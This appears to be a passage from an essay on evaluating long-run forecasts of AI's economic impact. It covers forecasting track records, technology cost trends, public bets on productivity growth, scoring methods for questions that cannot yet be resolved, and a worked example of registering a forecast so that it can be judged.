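Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that seldom change. The outcome was a declared weapon in only 12 percent of the 25-year nuclear questions, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 88 percent of the time. That person's average Brier score would have been 0.12, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50 percent.

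Easy comparisons raise the AUC, although answering "no" for every country doesn't, since that ranks no country above another. The 1988 list had 21 entries, of which three became declared nuclear powers. A forecaster who knows only that 12 of the others, such as Sweden, won't become nuclear powers, and guesses about the remaining nine, would have an AUC of 0.83. If the researchers added 12 more countries like Sweden, her AUC would rise to 0.90.

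The specialists' 0.97 is better than that, and easy questions can't by themselves explain their lead over the generalists, who answered the same questions. But the high absolute numbers are weak evidence about forecasting in general. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Their explanation for the difference between the two subjects draws on the political scientist Daniel Treisman. Specialists know which technical means and political motives a country needs to build a bomb. Borders change for many different local reasons, so knowledge of one conflict helps little in forecasting the next.

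Forecasting economic growth looks more like forecasting border changes. In Tetlock's earlier work on horizons of up to five years, experts had trouble beating predictions based on past frequencies when they forecast economic indicators. Average growth over a decade changes slowly, so a forecast that US growth will stay between 0 and 5 percent a year is very likely to be right. But a long run of such successes wouldn't show that the forecaster could recognize when an exception, explosive growth, was coming.

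Tetlock and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. If the risk of an event is constant, a probability p over five years implies a probability of 1 − (1 − p)⁵ over 25 years, so a 20 percent chance over five years becomes 67 percent over 25. Most participants who gave at least 10 percent for five years gave a lower probability for 25 years than this formula implies, and the proliferation specialists came closest to it. A judge can compare a forecaster's odds of explosive growth by 2035, 2050 and 2100 in a similar way. The risk may change over time, so a departure from the formula isn't necessarily a mistake, but the forecaster should be able to explain it.

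### Forecasts of technology costs

Researchers can test forecasts of technology costs on far more data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum and transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For each starting year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier costs, used them to predict the later costs, and measured the errors.

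The two most accurate formulas were Moore's law and Wright's law. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while in Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two usually gave similar predictions because production also grew at a fairly steady rate. For example, if production to date doubles every four years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, costs also fall by about 5.4 percent every year. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

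Another of the six formulas combined the two laws. It fitted past costs well but predicted later ones badly, because it had more adjustable parameters and so also fitted random variation in the past data.

#### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors of Moore's law should grow. They assumed that each year's percentage change in cost is a constant trend plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. The average squared error is then roughly proportional to

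horizon + horizon² ÷ years of data used to estimate the trend

The first term comes from shocks, which accumulate over the years. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which adds the same error again each year. The table shows the typical errors the formula gives, in multiples of one ordinary yearly shock.

| Horizon | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 33 years |
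|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years on 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

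Farmer and Lafond then used the corrected formula to forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, in 2013 dollars, and a two-thirds chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is wide, but it is based on thousands of measured errors, whereas experts usually set theirs by judgment. They also mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

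The study's test relied partly on hindsight. It began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slower than the formula predicted, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

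#### Why GDP effects are harder

Forecasts of solar panel prices are easier to check than forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, because prices are recorded when panels are sold, while the effect on GDP has to be estimated. Researchers can also combine dozens of technologies in one test of price forecasts, but they have far fewer economies to compare when testing forecasts of GDP effects.

Cost trends are also large compared with yearly noise. Solar prices fell by about 10 percent a year, and a typical yearly shock was about 15 percent. If the shocks are independent, the trend reaches two standard errors after (2 × 15 / 10)² = 9 years. The same calculation gave more than 1,800 years for the effect that Acemoglu expects AI to have on productivity.

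An accurate cost forecast is only one part of a growth forecast. During the years of the Solow paradox, an economist could have predicted the price of computing perfectly and still been wrong about growth.

### Whether short-run accuracy identifies good long-run forecasters

People have to decide which forecasts for 2100 to trust before they can check them. Short-term track records would help with that decision if forecasters who are accurate over a year or two were also accurate over decades, or at least agreed with one another about the distant future.

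In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probabilities they had given to what happened on four tests.

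| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, though, so they weren't simply cautious about all new technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

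Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favored the simple rules, much as it would favor someone who answered "no" to every question about nuclear weapons.

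Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100, so counting only the most accurate quarter of participants would hardly change the group's estimates. None of the forecasts for 2100 can be checked yet, so this doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over longer periods. The accuracy scores were also based on 38 questions, several of them closely related, so they partly reflect luck, which would weaken any real correlation.

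Tetlock's proliferation forecasts provide a more direct comparison, since outcomes are known at both 5 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at both. But the 25-year period includes the first five years, and Pakistan was the only case of proliferation in those five, so this is weak evidence that early success predicts later success.

More of the tournament's questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

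#### One-year forecasts of AI

A shorter-range survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published the results in a joint analysis with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Quantity | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
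|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
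| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The median forecasts of the four test scores missed by an average of 10 percentage points. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which raised two of the starting scores, to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. Even from those higher scores, a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30 points. Such a forecast is a poor benchmark for something improving this quickly, although it was hard to beat in the tournament.

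The same respondents were much further off about revenue, which is closer to what growth forecasters care about. The starting figure they saw was out of date, as the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. Higher revenue means customers are paying more for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

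The survey also compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The first group tended to predict faster progress on the tests. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight advantage could easily be chance. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away, because tests leave out much of what real jobs involve. Scores from a single year therefore give little reason to prefer one group's timeline to the other's.

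## Writing a forecast so that it can be judged

People who bet on a forecast usually word it more carefully than people who only publish one, because each side knows the other could exploit a gap in the terms. Even a well-worded bet can leave the most interesting question unanswered, as the best-known bet on AI and productivity shows.

### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Erik Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon that productivity growth in private US businesses outside farming would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for public long-term wagers, and the loser's money goes to charity. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* puts the stakes at $400 and quotes Brynjolfsson calling it "more of a reputational bet".

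Brynjolfsson argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery. He expected productivity to lag at first, as his J-curve describes, but for less than the 30 years or so that it lagged with electricity, because people can use AI without special hardware or skills. He also cited his own research, in which a language model raised customer service agents' productivity by as much as 34 percent.

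Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s. That rate would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners. Gordon expects some gains from AI, but nothing like the change from horses to trucks, and he doubts that AI can automate enough work to matter for the whole economy.

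#### The score so far

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put its index of output per hour at 120.0 for the second quarter, and average growth since late 2019 at 2.1 percent a year. Those figures imply that the index was about 104.8 at the end of 2019. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a later upward revision to the second quarter and growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third, which together bring the index to about 121.3.

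Productivity has risen by 15.7 percent in six and three quarter years, or 2.2 percent a year. Ten years of growth at 1.8 percent would add up to 19.5 percent. To win, Brynjolfsson needs productivity to rise only another 3.3 percent by the end of 2029, or about 1.0 percent a year.

His chance of getting it depends on the underlying growth rate. The table again assumes that annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is independent from one year to the next.

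| Underlying growth (percent a year) | Brynjolfsson's chance at the start of 2020 | His chance now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (Gordon's figure for the 2010s) | 7 percent | 55 percent |
| 1.5 (average from late 2007 to late 2019) | 26 percent | 73 percent |
| 2.1 (average since 1947) | 74 percent | 91 percent |

Even if growth now fell back to its 2010s pace, Brynjolfsson would be a slight favorite. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fourteen forecasters gave him a 66 percent chance in the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

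#### What the result will settle

The bet will show whether productivity grew faster than Gordon expected. The result is worth knowing because recent history supported his view and most official forecasters agreed with him. But 1.8 percent is below the average growth rate since 1947, so Brynjolfsson can win without a technological revolution.

The result also won't show whether AI was responsible, and economists already disagree about why productivity has sped up since 2022. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI has added perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese interview whose title means "Has AI really raised productivity?"). If he is right, productivity would have grown by about 2.1 percent a year without AI, and Brynjolfsson would still be ahead.

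Nearly a third of the gain so far had also arrived by 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, expects Brynjolfsson to win but thinks generative AI is too young to show up in national figures. He credits the machine learning of the 2010s instead. If Rock is right, a win for Brynjolfsson would be poor evidence about chatbots.

Gordon could also win for a reason unrelated to AI. If a pandemic or a financial crisis cut productivity in 2029, the average might end below 1.8 percent even if AI had worked as well as Brynjolfsson hoped.

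To bet on the cause of productivity growth, the two economists would have needed a second measure. They could have ranked industries by their use of AI in 2020 and bet on whether productivity would grow at least one percentage point a year faster in the top third than in the bottom third. That comparison has weaknesses too, but a general recovery from the pandemic wouldn't decide the bet.

The wording also leaves some room for argument if the result is close. The bureau's quarterly figures cover all nonfarm businesses, including government enterprises such as the Postal Service, while its series for *private* nonfarm business is annual. "Average" could mean the compound rate or the simple average of the quarterly rates, which is higher when growth varies. For example, growth of 10 percent one year and −6 percent the next has a simple average of 2 percent but a compound rate of only 1.7 percent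 a year. The wording also doesn't specify which data release to use, and revisions can move a ten-year average by a tenth of a percentage point.

### The Simon-Ehrlich bet

An older bet had clear terms and a clear winner, but people still argue about what it proved. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become scarcer. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to cause shortages, accepted with two colleagues. They picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them any increase in the basket's inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and they would pay him any decrease.

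World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. The basket had lost about 58 percent of its value, so Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later tested the same bet over other decades in "Luck or Skill? An Examination of the Ehrlich-Simon Bet" (2010). They found that Ehrlich would have won in about 60% of the ten-year periods since 1900. Simon was lucky that the bet started in 1980, when metal prices were high after the inflation of the 1970s.

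This doesn't mean Ehrlich was right about scarcity. A century contains only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38 percent of the time. The study shows that the choice of decade mattered a great deal, so the result is weak evidence for either man's theory. Prices also moved for reasons unrelated to either theory. For example, an international cartel propped up the price of tin until the cartel collapsed in 1985.

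Simon and Ehrlich could have reduced the role of luck by betting a smaller amount on each of several periods, such as 1980–90, 1985–95 and 1990–2000. Because the periods overlap, the three results would provide less evidence than three independent tests, but one unusual starting price would no longer decide the whole bet. A productivity forecaster can also reduce the role of luck by registering forecasts of five-, ten- and fifteen-year averages.

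### Odds, close calls and the value of money

Long Bets requires even odds and at least $200 from each side, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Even odds reveal little about how confident each side is. Brynjolfsson and Gordon each presumably thought he was more likely than not to win, but either could have been nearly certain or almost undecided.

The recent bet on explosive growth is more informative. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others that, by the end of 2033, US GDP per person would not have grown by 15 percent within a year. Moll's side staked $240,000 against $60,000. At these odds, the bet is attractive to MacAskill's side if they think the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and to Moll's side if they think it is below.

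The terms also anticipate several disputes:

- They name the exact series, down to its code in the national accounts.
- They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.
- They count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.
- If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet.

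The parties left one gap by agreeing to choose a neutral arbiter only if a dispute arises, when each side will know which candidates favor it. The threshold also tests only the extreme case. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win his bet even though his forecast had failed.

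A further problem is that the stated odds may understate how likely the optimists think a boom is, because explosive growth might make most people so rich that an extra dollar would mean little to them. Someone who would value a dollar half as much in that world should accept odds of 4 to 1 only if they think the chance of explosive growth is above a third, rather than the fifth that would be enough if a dollar kept its value to them. A bettor who fears that AI will kill everyone has even less reason to bet on that outcome, because nobody could collect.

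A similar bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which runs to 2043, deals with part of this. *Explosive Growth Bet* explains that they set the stakes in shares of a stock index fund, $4,000 worth against $1,000 worth at July 2023 prices, so neither side loses 20 years of investment returns. The prize should also grow if an AI boom raises share prices. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year. The energy condition helps if the output statistics miss much of the growth, but it also lets him win without an economic boom.

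### Rewarding forecasters before the outcome is known

A bet that settles in 2100 gives people today little reason to forecast carefully. Some outcomes will never be known, such as how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward good forecasts in such cases, all of which use other people's beliefs in place of the missing outcome.

#### Reciprocal scoring

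Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed one method in "Reciprocal Scoring: A Method for Forecasting Unanswerable Questions" (2021). Each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who try to predict the median of her group. The groups can't talk to each other. If a forecaster believes the others are trying hard to find the right answer, her best guess about their answer is usually her best guess about the truth.

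The researchers first tried the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored on the actual outcomes. They then used the method to estimate how many deaths different COVID-19 policies would prevent, a number nobody could observe directly.

The main objection is that the method rewards agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy. Suppose an economist has good evidence that AI will add one percentage point to growth, but she knows that the other group hasn't seen this evidence and will forecast 0.3. She scores best by forecasting 0.3 too, so her forecast leaves out the information it should contain.

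Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal performance that it later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. A participant who had said 60 percent would have received a penalty of 0.33 if forecasts were scored by their squared distance from the group's figure, while someone who repeated that figure would have received none. If forecasts were scored by their squared distance from the actual outcome, the first participant's penalty would have been 0.16 and the second's 0.95.

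#### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to ensure that whoever supplies the substitute outcome knows more than the people being scored. Participants give probabilities in turn, and each can see the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has some chance of ending. The final forecast then replaces the outcome, and the organizers use it to pay all but a few participants.

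The payment is a version of the logarithmic score. It weights the score for "yes" by the final probability of yes, and the score for "no" by the final probability of no:

payment = final probability × ln(forecast) + (1 − final probability) × ln(1 − forecast)

If the final forecast is 40 percent, a participant who said 40 percent scores −0.673 and one who said 30 percent scores −0.696, where higher is better. In practice the organizers would add a fixed sum so that people get paid. A participant who believes 30 percent should expect later forecasts to average 30 percent, because she can't predict which way new information will move them. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, provided that the later participants are honest too.

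That proviso is the weak point, because if everyone expects the final forecast to be 50 percent regardless of the evidence, everyone does best by saying 50 percent, and the market can settle there without anyone losing money. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes a related objection, calling an ordinary prediction market that pays out on its own final price a "bubble without a fundamental value".

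The support for the new design is mostly theoretical. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate predicted 75 percent of the results correctly, and its organizers paid participants according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. This is weak evidence for the design because the traders expected to be paid on the real results when they made their forecasts, so they had the usual reasons to be accurate. A better test would run the new kind of market on questions with known answers, tell participants how they will be paid, and compare their accuracy with that of an ordinary market.

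#### Interest rates

Investors already stake trillions of dollars on the distant future, and Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" that their expectations should be visible in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, lenders can demand a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a standard model:

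real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth of consumption)

If impatience is 1 percent and the dislike of uneven consumption is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save, so expecting either rapid growth or extinction from AI should push real interest rates up.

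An investor who foresees a boom can bet against long-term bonds now and profit as soon as other investors come to agree with her and bond prices fall, whereas a bet that runs for decades pays only at the end. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that, across countries and periods, real interest rates on long-term bonds tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they first published the argument in 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

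Interest rates are much less sensitive to a *possible* boom than the formula suggests. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years. After explosive growth, $100 would mean almost nothing to its owner, so in the extreme case she values the bond only for the futures without a boom. A 20 percent chance of a boom can therefore lower the bond's price by at most 20 percent, which raises its yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. Government borrowing, central bank policy or the AI companies' own demand for loans could easily have an effect of that size.

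Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but weak evidence that they rule it out. Investors could also all be wrong. And if workers expect AI to take their jobs while a few owners collect the gains, they may save more, which would push rates down even if a boom were coming.

All three methods can give people a reason to think carefully, and they may be the only incentive available for a forecast to 2100. A judge shouldn't count their results as validation, because none of them compares the forecast with the outcome.

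### A model registration

Most AI growth forecasts cover a short enough period that forecasters can write down how to judge them. Suppose an economist believes AI will add one percentage point a year to US productivity growth over the next ten years, on top of 1.5 percent from other sources. Before the decade begins, she could publish the following registration.

| Item | What she writes | Failure it guards against |
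|---|---|---|
| Quantity and series | Growth of output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector, from the quarterly index of the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Switching to GDP, TFP or welfare if one of them looks better |
| Dates | The compound annual rate from the last quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2036, with no extension | Saying that the gains will come later |
| Vintage | Both index values come from the bureau's first release after October 2037. If the definition has changed, the last release under the old one counts, and the judges estimate any missing years | Choosing the more convenient revision |
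| Probabilities | A probability for each range of growth, scored with the logarithmic rule | Claiming success because the outcome was "within the range of possibilities" |
| Benchmark | A bell curve centered on 2.1 percent, the average since 1947, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points | Taking credit for a result that a simple rule also predicted |
| Conditions | None for the main forecast, so recessions and wars count. A second forecast, of 3.5 percent a year for 2031–36, applies only if AI reaches the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey by the end of 2030 | Blaming a miss on an assumption that nobody had stated |
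| Judges | One person named by the economist, one by a named critic, and a third chosen by those two, each with a substitute. They vote on the condition by March 31, 2031 | Deciding whether the condition was met after seeing the growth figures |
| Intermediate indicators | Expected values for AI use, savings and industry growth | Being right about the total for the wrong reasons |
| Abandonment | Results that would make her give up the model | Rescuing the model with a new assumption after every miss |
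| Archive | The text, data and code, stored with a date in two public archives | Editing the forecast later, or losing it |

A forecast needs to be stored in two archives because one can fail. The Long Bets website was effectively unusable for several years, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

#### The probabilities

These are the economist's probabilities for average growth from 2026 to 2036, next to those of the benchmark:

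| Productivity growth (percent a year) | Economist | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 4 percent | 12 percent |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 8 percent | 14 percent |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 15 percent | 19 percent |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 23 percent | 21 percent |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 22 percent | 17 percent |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 20 percent | 15 percent |
| Above 4.0 | 8 percent | 2 percent |

Her median is 2.5 percent. If growth turns out to be 2.6 percent, almost exactly what she expected, she will have given the range containing it only 1.3 times the probability that the benchmark did. She would beat the benchmark, but that would be little reason to become more confident in her model. By writing out both columns, she can see in advance that most of the evidence about her model will have to come from the rest of the registration.

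#### The indicators

She can work backward from her forecast to what has to happen on the way. One extra point of labor productivity growth a year for ten years corresponds to a TFP gain of about 7 percent. In Acemoglu's formula, with a labor share of 57 percent, she needs a combination of use and savings like this one:

| Compared with 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of work hours in which people use AI | 12 percent | 20 percent | 31 percent |
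| Average saving in labor costs during those hours | 30 percent | 35 percent | 40 percent |
| Resulting gain in TFP | 2.1 percent | 4.0 percent | 7.1 percent |

The first row needs a named survey that uses the same question every year. The second needs experiments on a random sample of the tasks people do with AI, since tasks chosen by researchers may be unusually easy. The table also shows how much would have to happen for the forecast to be right. An economist who finds the 2028 column implausible should lower her forecast before publishing it.

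She adds another indicator to separate AI's effect on productivity from other influences. From 2026 to 2031, productivity should grow at least one percentage point a year faster in the third of industries that use AI most than in the third that use it least. She fixes the list of industries at the start. She also checks how often the gap between these groups exceeded one point in five-year periods before 2020. If it often did, a large gap after 2026 would be weak evidence of AI's effect, and she would need a higher threshold or a different comparison.

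#### When to abandon the model

The economist names three results that would change her mind, and says which part of the model each would count against:

1. By 2031 the extra share of work hours is below 8 percent. Her account of adoption is then wrong, and she withdraws it.
2. By 2031 use and savings are as high as she expected, but the heavy users of AI have gained less than 0.3 points a year on the light users. She then gives up the step from time saved to output produced, which is the core of the model.
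3. Growth over the whole decade is below 1.0 percent a year. She then gives up the forecast as a whole, whatever the indicators show.

She may publish a new forecast after any of these results, but the judges still score the old one in 2037. Otherwise she could replace each failing forecast with a safer one and finish the decade with an excellent record.

These rules can also make her abandon a good model. By her own probabilities, growth has a 4 percent chance of falling below 1.0 percent even if the model is right. The second rule is riskier, because AI could raise productivity in all industries by making software cheaper, leaving little difference between them. If she considers that likely, she has to say so now and name another sign of it, such as light users paying less for software that does the same job. If she first raises the possibility in 2031, the judges should treat it as an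 excuse.
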